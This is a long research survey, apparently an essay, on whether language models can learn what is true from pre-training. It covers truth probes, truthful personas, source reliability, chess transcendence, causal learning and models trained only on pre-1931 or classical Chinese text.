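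The results give less support to the sceptics' conclusion that models only imitate. A model that works out a bakery's maintenance costs from the wrong oven temperature is reasoning from a false premise, but it fails to doubt that premise even after another model has pointed out the contradictions. To find out whether this failure is permanent, researchers would have to give such a model real-world results, such as cakes that burned at 450°F, and see whether it corrected the temperature.

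## Can a model tell reliable text from unreliable text without labels?

Nobody tells a model during pre-training which pages are reliable. But if false statements are concentrated on certain pages, or come from certain authors, a model that recognises the kind of page can better predict the rest of it. Pre-training could then make a model sensitive to reliability even though the loss does not measure truth. Researchers have found signs of this sensitivity in the internal activity of language models, but it is unclear how much those signs reflect truth and how much they reflect common beliefs.

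### Do false statements cluster?

In the 2011 flight data, Orbitz was right 98% of the time, and one group of copying sites only 53%. If half of the statements in a corpus came from a site that is wrong 2% of the time and half from one that is wrong 47% of the time, about 25% of all statements would be wrong. But once a reader has spotted one wrong statement on a page, another statement on that page has about a 45% chance of being wrong, because the page probably comes from the worse site. To spot the first error, the reader has to know the right answer already, perhaps from other pages.

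*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* calls this pattern the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. As evidence, the researchers used a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.09% of the events were labelled "certain-false". Two events from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. If one event has this label, the chance that another in the same article also has it is therefore 0.0009/0.0209, or about 4%, compared with about 2% for events overall.

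However, these figures show that denials cluster, not that false claims do. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators judged each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" means that the text presents the event as something that did not happen. In the sentence "The army did not attack the city", the attack would get this label even if the sentence is true. It is not surprising that denials cluster, since an article about a cancelled tour will mention several concerts that never took place. The articles also come from Wikipedia, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), although the truth-encoding paper describes them as news.

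The clustering is also weak. Knowing the label of one event reduces the uncertainty about another by only about 0.0003 bits on average, whereas recognising the kind of page saved 0.28 bits in the earlier example where 40% of pages were truthful. The differences between flight websites are better evidence that errors cluster by source, although they cover only one subject.

### How a network could learn to mark false statements

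The researchers then built an artificial corpus in which falsehoods cluster perfectly. Each text contains two subjects and an answer for each, such as France's capital and Paris, then Churchill's nationality and British. In a fixed share of the texts both answers are right, and in the rest both are random. A model predicts best if it is confident about the second answer only when the first was right. All the texts are written in the same style, so the model can only recognise false ones by comparing the first answer with what it has learned from other texts. If there are many possible answers, recognising the false texts lowers the model's loss by 1 bit per text when half of them are false, but by only 0.08 bits when 1% are.

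The smallest model in the paper has a single layer, which makes it possible to see how it does this. The model represents what it has read as a vector, a long list of numbers. When it reads "France's capital", it adds a component for Paris, the answer it has memorised. When it reads the answer given in the text, it subtracts a component for that answer. The two components cancel if the answer given is Paris, but both remain if it is Rome. Something similar happens with the subjects, so a false statement leaves four components where a true one leaves none. If the components each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the leftover vector has length 2 after a false statement and 0 after a true one.

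A normalisation step then scales the vector to a fixed length, so the more leftovers it contains, the smaller its other components become, including the one for "British". After a false statement, the leftover component for Paris also gets the same score as the one for "British", so the model is less confident about Churchill. The researchers proved that a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones after normalisation. This simple classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

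In a version where training adjusted every part of the network, 99% of the texts were true. The model memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, and by then it gave the right second answer a probability of nearly 1 even in false texts. It began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. As it learned to recognise falsehood, it became less likely to give the right answer in false texts. The same ability appeared when only one text in a thousand was false, but not when every text was true.

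Real models show some of the same behaviour. The researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on open web data, using passages whose statements were either all true or all false. They tested how well a probe could tell the two kinds apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The probe scored 0.47 after 1,000 training steps, 0.67 after 10,000 and 0.83 at the end. Meanwhile, the share of test facts the model could complete rose from under 1% to 55% and then 88%. Both measures improved together for much of the training, without the clear separation seen in the small model, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation produced the signal in Pythia. The small model shows one way such a signal could arise, but it may arise differently in larger models.

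### Truthful and untruthful personas

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues had earlier proposed that models group authors by what they have in common. Authors who are usually right may share a formal style or agree on certain facts, and together they form a truthful persona. If a model can infer from the first lines of a page that the author belongs to this group, it can predict that the author will be right about other subjects too.

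They tested this by training small models from scratch on equations by imaginary authors. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, "3 op 2" equals 5 if "op" truly means addition, but an author who takes it for subtraction writes 1. In one corpus, authors A and B used the true meanings of all four operators at least 80% of the time, and author C at most 20% of the time. Four other authors wrote equations with only three of the operators. When the model completed equations by these authors that used the fourth operator, it tended to give true answers for an author who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had not.

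In a second corpus, authors A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The corpus still contained the true meaning of every operator, but no group of authors was reliable in general. The model now gave false answers even for the most truthful newer author, because the most similar older author was wrong about the fourth operator.

A model can thus use an author's accuracy on some questions to judge how reliable the author is on others. On the web, whether this works depends on how often people who are right about one subject are also right about others. The experiment also made the task easier by starting every equation with its author's name, whereas a model often has to infer the author of a web page from the text.

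Joshi and colleagues also looked for personas in a real model, Alpaca, which had already learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Its share of truthful answers to the remaining questions, which were about other facts, rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. Fine-tuning on two sets of ordinary questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise.

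Some of the gain may come from a shortcut of answering "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. But training on false answers reduced that share to 31%, so some effect of training carried over from one collection to the other.

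### Learning which sources to trust

Programs could estimate the reliability of websites from their contents before today's language models existed. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web and scored 119 million pages by how many of their facts appeared to be correct. Their method also allowed for extraction errors, so that these would not lower a page's score. However, they designed it to judge sources, while a language model would have to learn to do this as a by-product of prediction.

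A more direct test is whether a model learns more from a source that has proved reliable before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one for definitions that always agreed with the questions and answers and the other for definitions that never did.

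In the next stage, the model was trained only on new definitions, with no questions. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a new tag. Afterwards, the model did better on questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent, and larger in bigger models. This suggests that a source's record can affect how much a model learns from the source's later text, as well as how the model continues the source's pages.

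But a source counted as reliable in this experiment if it agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model because they appear to support one another. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers, so it could also learn a trusted source's occasional mistakes. It remains unexplained why the model did even better with the new tag than with the reliable one on a test that asked for the person's name.

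According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of media literacy for language models, pre-training mixes documents from very different sources without marking where they come from. Models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, and they did poorly on a fairly simple test of this. A scientific style is easy to imitate, so a model that relies on style could trust a well-written fake.

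Developers can instead put the web address in front of each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models then learn more from the same amount of text. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes worked just as well, so the models evidently needed only a sign of which documents belonged together, not the information that a site was, say, an encyclopedia. A few sites supply much of the text. In one corpus, the most common 0.2% of addresses accounted for 41.6% of the data, so a model can train on many documents from each of these sites.

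The size of the benefit is less certain. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training in the same way. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which uses artificial languages, found an improvement only on tasks with long prompts. Perhaps a short prompt contains too little text for the model to infer what kind of source it comes from. Better benchmark scores also don't show that a model has learned to favor claims from more accurate sites.

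Models seem to absorb the reputations of well-known news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared the credibility that text-and-image models assign to eight outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and found some agreement. Those ratings are contested and focus on the English-speaking world. A model could learn that an outlet is respected from how people write about it, without comparing the outlet's claims with anything else.

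### True, or just widely believed?

In the artificial corpus about capitals and nationalities, the right answer to each question is also the most common one, so a network that learned to mark rare answers as false would behave the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the training data. If 10,000 pages repeat the popular rule about folding paper and ten contradict it, the same mechanism would mark the correction as false.

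*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* separates the two possibilities better, with a test of 287 surprising truths and 277 common misconceptions. One of the truths is that silver conducts electricity better than copper, which sounds false to many people. The paper tests OLMo3 and Apertus, open models whose developers released many intermediate versions. Ordinary benchmark scores stayed stable during pre-training, but on this test the models kept switching between judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true.

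Such switches can be extreme. On another test in the same set, the examples in the prompt happen to have the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. One more training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging several versions of the model reduced the problem without removing it. The researchers suspect that general rules and shallow patterns compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training text affects which one the model uses. Larger models followed the general rule more often.

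In the test of surprising truths, though, all the examples in the prompts are obviously true or obviously false, so "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true" fit them equally well. A model that follows the second rule may still represent which claims are true. The switching shows that pre-training doesn't reliably make truth more prominent than sounding true, but not that the model loses the distinction each time.

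Probes could in principle detect a distinction that a model's answers don't reveal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also work on logical variations of them and on answers to questions, but only in more capable models. Memorizing common sayings would not be enough to produce this result. The researchers concede that their probes may measure something other than truth, since pre-training is largely imitation of human text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe may pick up how researchers labelled the statements rather than what the model knows. A probe with only two categories also has to call every statement true or false, even if it is contested or about something the model has never read about.

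Another possibility is that probes detect what the model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that this signal helps to predict whether a model will take back a wrong answer, even though it doesn't always match whether the answer is correct. The signal would then be useful for predicting behaviour but less reliable as a guide to truth, because a model can firmly believe a misconception.

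The best evidence that models separate truth from common belief concerns the beliefs of earlier periods. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked for a signal that distinguishes what people of an era believed from what was false for that era. This signal was almost at right angles to the one for truth in the model's internal activity, so a claim's position on one barely predicts its position on the other. But modern authors have corrected many old beliefs, so a model can learn from text both that people once believed something and that it is false. Misconceptions that almost everyone still holds are harder because few pages identify them as false.

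### Knowing and saying

A model may write a claim even if it represents that claim as false. For example, anyone predicting the text of a vampire story has to know that vampires avoid sunlight and that they don't exist, but in most scenes should mention only that they avoid sunlight.

In the equation experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to read possible answers from the model's internal activity just before it completed an equation. For the untruthful author, one probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time and another recovered the false answer 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded 48% and 25% of the time. The model apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that fit the author.

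The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 behaves as though it makes a similar choice. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports that putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of true ones, lowered the model's probability for the correct ending by a factor of about 4.6. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity, while it was reading, in the direction that separates true statements from false ones. The probability of the correct ending tended to recover, even though the false sentences were still in the prompt. The model still had the knowledge, but the false context had made it less likely to express it.

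False answers of this kind are relatively easy to correct. If the true answer is already in the network, further training only has to change which answer the model gives. That would explain why Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Alpaca on 20% of the TruthfulQA questions worked about as well as fine-tuning it on 80%.

A false answer is much harder to correct when the model represents it as true. Prompting the model to write as a more careful author doesn't help then, because the text it writes as that author contains the same mistake. With GPT-3, the prompt that encouraged truthful answers mostly led to refusals, so the wrong persona was probably not its only problem. Of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models, the most plausible were the ones they could not detect in the models' internal activity. To find the direction for truth in the first place, researchers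 also need some statements they already know to be true or false, and the model had no such labels in pre-training.

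## Can a model that only reads learn what its authors did not know?

Imitators sometimes outperform the people they imitate, and this can happen in several ways. That is an objection to the knowledge-ceiling argument, which holds that a model can't learn more than people knew because it learns by imitating them. If that argument is right, even a model that perfectly sorted reliable pages from unreliable ones would know only what the reliable authors knew.

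### Playing better than the players

Chess is a convenient test because ratings measure skill fairly precisely. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in records of human games, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass its players.

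The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a good move a 40% probability and each of two blunders 30%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time. This rises to about 90% at 0.1 and almost 100% near zero.

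Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that matches its data can't beat the best player it learned from if it runs at a temperature of 1 and every player contributes equally in every position. The model's choices are then an average of the players' choices, so its results are an average of their results, which can't be higher than the best player's.

An example with three players shows what a low temperature changes. Each player faces the same three positions, plays two correctly and blunders in one, a different one for each player. The model's training data therefore contains two correct moves and one blunder for every position. If the model picks moves in proportion to these frequencies, it is right two thirds of the time, like the players. Lowering the temperature makes it favor the most common move, and if it always picks that move, it is right in all three positions.

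As with counting web pages, this doesn't help with shared mistakes. If all three players make the same blunder in the same position, the model gets that position wrong at any temperature.

In the real games, the benefit came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature increased the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonably and lose through an occasional blunder.

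Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that random slips alone don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. They found that moves varied less in the higher-rated group's games, which would give a vote fewer different moves to combine. They could measure this only in positions that occurred many times, and three models are a small sample. If they are right, the method works worst on the games of strong players, where it would be most useful, because strong players tend to make the same mistakes.

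They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. If a position appears in the training games, a vote can only select a move that somebody has already played.

### Putting different people's knowledge together

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested other ways a model could surpass its sources. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and trained models on paragraphs by imaginary experts who each knew some of the facts. When 100 experts each got 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as the experts, as the chess result would suggest.

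A model can also do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal pages and the cryptographer writes 80% of the cryptographic ones, a model that reproduces the pages' answers in the same proportions is right 82% of the time, even without a low sampling temperature.

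Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts a and b, a model which matches their pages can beat both only if the average of

(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)

over the test questions is greater than zero. Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is the share of the pages on that question that the expert wrote. In the example the average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If each expert wrote mostly about the other's subject, it would be negative, and the model would be right only 58% of the time.

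Training on text by many experts can overcome a misconception that non-experts share, provided the non-experts write fairly little about the subject. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts who wrote mainly about their own areas. People online are less likely to stick to what they know, and pages repeating a popular misconception about diet may far outnumber pages written by nutritionists.

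In all of these cases, somebody already knew each answer. Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know the town where an inventor was born, and another might know the river that runs through that town, but neither knows which river runs through the inventor's birthplace. The experts made no mistakes, and the training text included 80,000 facts that combined two pieces of knowledge held by the same expert. The model then had to combine facts from different experts.

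The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as choosing the most common answer of the right type. More varied phrasing in the training text raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, the name of the town, raised it to over 60%.

A model trained only on text can therefore give correct answers that none of the text's authors knew, so their combined knowledge is not a strict upper limit. The gain is small, though, because each answer was only one step away from what the experts had written. The model reproduced the separate facts almost perfectly, but it usually failed to combine them unless it wrote out the step in between. Abreu and colleagues' framework excludes what they call skill discovery, which would be closer to what people usually mean by going beyond human knowledge.

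### What a corpus implies

Some enthusiasts for pre-training go much further and argue that the limit on what a corpus can teach is what its texts together imply about the world, which may be far more than any one of its authors knew.

Human readers have made discoveries by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome have unusually thick blood. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support.

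Mathematics is an even better case, since the axioms and rules in any textbook imply countless theorems that nobody has proved. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton list new theorems among the insights that existing human data cannot capture. A sufficiently capable reader could derive these theorems without making any new observations, even though no page contains them. The difficulty is how much searching this may take.

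A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that anyone could get such an answer out of a base model. Even if a model had worked out the answer to a famous open problem, it would still predict that the next sentence calls the problem unsolved, just as it would for the cause of Alzheimer's disease. Suppose it gave the right answer a probability of one in a million. Someone could generate several million answers, but would then have to recognise the right one. They could instead add clues to the prompt, but if each clue doubled the probability, they would need about 19 to reach 50%, and a person who could supply 19 good clues might be close to solving the problem already.

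Training the model to answer questions doesn't remove this obstacle. The model learns from examples to predict what a helpful respondent would write, and a helpful respondent would say that nobody knows the answer to an open problem.

This objection is strong for famous problems but much weaker for questions that nobody has asked. Before 1986, nobody had thought to ask how fish oil affects Raynaud's syndrome, so no page said the effect was unknown, and a model would have had no standard reply to repeat. In the experiment with combined facts, no text described the answers as unknown either, and the models got some of them right.

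A more basic problem is that the texts may fit several hypotheses equally well. If so, even a perfect reader with unlimited time to think could not tell which one is true.

### What observation cannot settle

The standard example of this problem is cause and effect. Suppose a survey records whether people take a daily walk (X = 1 if they do) and whether they are in good health (Y = 1 if they are). Half of them walk, half are healthy, and the two answers agree in 80% of cases:

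| | Healthy (Y = 1) | Not healthy (Y = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walks (X = 1) | 40% | 10% |
| Doesn't walk (X = 0) | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps walking makes people healthy, or perhaps healthy people feel like walking. Both explanations would produce exactly this table. As with sources of unknown reliability, more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is right, because each response is equally likely under either explanation.

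The explanations imply different results if someone made people walk. If walking causes health, 80% of those people would be healthy. If health causes walking, making them walk would not affect their health, and 50% would be healthy. In the usual notation, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.8 in both cases, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

A small experiment would tell them apart. If 20 people were made to walk and 16 turned out healthy, the odds that walking causes health would rise from even to about 47 to 1. Each healthy walker would multiply the odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each unhealthy one by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

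Observation alone can sometimes reveal something about causes, especially when there are more than two variables. Suppose rain and sprinkler use are not correlated with each other, but both are correlated with wet grass. Wet grass is then unlikely to be the cause of both, because a shared cause would normally make them correlated. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, acknowledge such cases but point out that observations are generally not enough to determine causes.

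### Learning from other people's experiments

Besides surveys, however, a corpus includes clinical trials, repair manuals, recipes and a vast number of stories in which somebody does something and something else happens. If researchers have assigned people to walk and published the results, a model can read which explanation was right. It hasn't done an experiment, but its evidence about causes includes what happened when other people intervened.

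Some researchers reply that models only recite the causal facts that people have written down. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner can pick up the more general skill of finding causes for itself. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments.

Their learner watched an expert deal with systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed every time. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects on the others. Then it received a goal, such as maximizing E, and used these observations to choose the best action. The learner was trained only to imitate the expert's actions.

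In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the learner new systems in which changing D was the best way to influence E, or in which the strongest influence on E passed through D. The learner experimented on these systems, discovered the connection and earned close to the highest possible reward, which it could not have done by memorising which variables mattered in training. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far.

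The learner could also choose which experiments to do. In one version, a cue marked five of the ten variables as relevant, and the learner experimented on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

Lampinen and colleagues report a similar ability in a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pre-trained. It could apply an experimentation strategy to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

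The imitation probably works partly because the expert starts out as ignorant as the learner. In the earlier example of the prize and the frog, the expert already knew which box to open, so copying that choice taught the imitator nothing about where the prize was. Here the expert's first actions are useful to anyone who copies them, whatever the system is like.

These results weaken the claim that a learner has to act during training to understand causes, but a learner may still need to act later. In a follow-up experiment, the learner had to intervene at test time because observing the new system was not enough. A base model that has read thousands of trial reports might design a good trial of a new drug, but somebody would still have to run it. If nobody has done an experiment and nothing in the corpus implies its result, the model can't learn that result by reading.

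### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Silver and Sutton support the idea of a ceiling with a thought experiment about models trained in earlier periods. They suggest that an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, and one trained 1,000 years ago by the will of God. One trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago quantum mechanics. To get from each way of thinking to the next, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and change their principles based on the results.

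It is hard to disagree that this progress as a whole required experiments. But in their example, Silver and Sutton don't distinguish experiments already published from those still to come. When Albert Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and physicists had long known that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. A reader in 1911 could have found both facts in print. Astronomers didn't carry out the famous test of the theory, on starlight passing the sun during an eclipse, until 1919.

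Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself. Researchers can't answer this by telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. They have to train a model from scratch on old text.

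Several groups have now built models of this kind. The largest described by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, is talkie, which learned from English text published before 1931. They compared it with their own TypewriterLM and others on a test of easy school science questions, where guessing would typically score about 25%:

| Model | Training text | Parameters | Score |
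| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

The comparison somewhat understates the historical models' ability, because some of the questions assume modern knowledge. Even so, the best of them performs about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Nobody would expect GPT-2 XL to make a major discovery in physics, so if one of these models failed to discover relativity, we would learn little about the limits of reading.

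*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) proposes testing such models on discoveries made after their cut-off dates. Its examples for talkie are Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. It does not report testing talkie on any of them.

Researchers tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years later. Each model received some example programs in its prompt and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models improved slowly with size but did far worse than models trained on the web. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a slight change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five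 places along the alphabet, and one of the models, talkie, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

That solution suggests the model has some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, as Levine and colleagues say. But the prompt supplied nearly everything else. The solution shows that the model can apply an old idea in an unfamiliar notation, which is much less than inventing the computer would require.

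Models trained on old text also tend to explain new things with old ideas, much as Silver and Sutton would predict. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese that explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials discussing manufacturing quotas. It explained artificial intelligence through Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma, and Bitcoin through the Zhou dynasty's rules for ritual jade.

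These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model received only a word it had never seen, without any information about what it referred to. A scholar from the period would also have had to guess, though a sensible one might have admitted to guessing. The paper also shows GPT-2 XL inventing facts just as fluently, including that Franklin became the fourth American president in 1789, so the problem isn't limited to models trained on old text.

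Predicting the future is another unfair test of discovery, because much of what happens doesn't follow from anything already written. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Many well-informed people in 1930 would have answered similarly.

### Problems with the historical test

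If a historical model produced a later discovery, researchers would first have to rule out that its training text described that discovery. Old documents often come with modern introductions, footnotes or wrong dates. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. The current version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards.

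Later training can also let modern ideas in. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's responses and to hold practice conversations with it, and they admit that this inevitably shaped its behaviour. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training TypewriterLM on responses that used only words from a passage of the historical source and a short list of common function words.

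Researchers usually check a model's cut-off date by measuring how well it predicts descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cut-off dates, while a modern model's performance changed little with the year of the event.

But the boundary isn't sharp. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model whose text was supposed to end in 1840, and found "a ramp, not a step". The model's surprise began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that made up much of the later text stopped in 1820, and officials compiled the next set only in 1856. People write about most events only later, so a model with a cut-off of 1911 would probably have learned less about the physics of 1910 than a physicist at the time knew. Models trained on other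 old texts showed a similar rise whether or not their corpora ended in 1840, so a rise doesn't prove that the cut-off caused it.

Some of a model's failures could come from poor data rather than from learning only by reading. All of talkie's text comes from paper, and the programs that convert scanned pages into text make many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions typed by people. Some automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. It did better on knowledge questions, but removing those that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers.

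For now, the historical test gives little support to either side. It could become more informative as the models grow. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Researchers could test such a model fairly without requiring it to produce a complete theory of relativity. They could describe several rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, including some that physicists of the time took seriously, and see whether the model picks the right one and can identify an observation that would decide between them.

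### Reasoning against what one has read

Suppose someone in 1543 had a language model trained largely on the writings of the Church and asked it whether Copernicus was right that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most of its training text would contradict him. Could the model reach a different view by reasoning from that text alone?

Researchers have begun to study this ability in today's models, partly by measuring confirmation bias, which they can do without knowing the right answers. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 70% before reasoning about it. Good reasoning might raise or lower that figure, but the average over many such claims should stay at 70%. If the average predictably rises to 80%, the model should have started at 80%. A model has confirmation bias when its reasoning predictably moves its estimates further in the direction they already leaned. Models with more of this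 bias did worse at forecasting events and at judging academic papers.

Truth-seeking may not be a single skill that a model can learn. Training that improved one measure of it was useless or harmful on another about half the time, though the researchers regard their results as preliminary. They also measured how consistent a model's answers were with one another. Users tended to rate the more consistent models more highly, but users may like false answers, and a library of theology can be very consistent whether or not it is true. The experiments with implanted false facts are also discouraging, because longer reasoning hardly ever made a model give up a plausible falsehood. All of these were modern models with some training after pre-training, so the findings don't show what a model that learned better from reading could do.

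Copernicus is a harder example than it seems. His system predicted the planets' positions about as well as the old one, and nobody could detect the small yearly shifts in the stars that a moving Earth should cause. His system did explain more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. A careful reader in 1543 might reasonably have become less sure that the Earth stood still, without concluding that it moved.

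In 1610, Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. This ruled out the old system, but not a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. A reader could have worked out beforehand that the phases of Venus would distinguish Copernicus's system from the old one, but someone had to observe Venus to find out which phases it shows.

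## Does learning by trial and error after pre-training remove the limit?

A model can find out within seconds whether a program it has written works. Developers use such results in reinforcement learning after pre-training, so a finished model has had some feedback on its own attempts, which a base model lacks. People who consider pre-training the wrong foundation reply that the finished model still starts from human text, and that this will hold it back.

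### Does imitation give a model a useful start?

Imitating people lets a model get some answers right, and Patel thinks later training can build on this. Sutton objects that there is no prior without a ground truth. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel conceded that pre-training only teaches a model what a person was likely to say, but he thinks it matters more whether this helps the model learn from ground truth later. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and write whole applications, and he argues that they could not have done this without pre-training the models first.

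Patel also argues that imitation is a kind of RL in which each episode lasts one token. The model guesses the next token and gets a reward for guessing well.

The comparison is useful but not exact. Suppose a model picks a token and earns one point if it matches the token in the corpus. If 70% of pages complete a sentence with A and 30% with B, a model that picks A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) points on average. This is highest at q = 1, so trial and error would teach the model to pick A every time, while pre-training teaches it to match the 70/30 split.

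Trial and error would also be much slower than pre-training. If the model gives the actual token a probability of p, a pre-training step moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p, which raises log p fastest. With trial and error, the average step is p ∇ log p, because the model earns a point only when it picks that token. At p = 1/50,000, the average step is 50,000 times smaller. In pre-training, the model is given the right token even when it would almost never have guessed it. This difference supports Patel's practical point better than his claim that the two methods are continuous.

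Sutton also objects that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He told Patel that language models in some ways fit his bitter lesson, since they use massive computation, but only up to the limits of the internet. He said that adding more human knowledge improves them, which "feels good", but he expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them.

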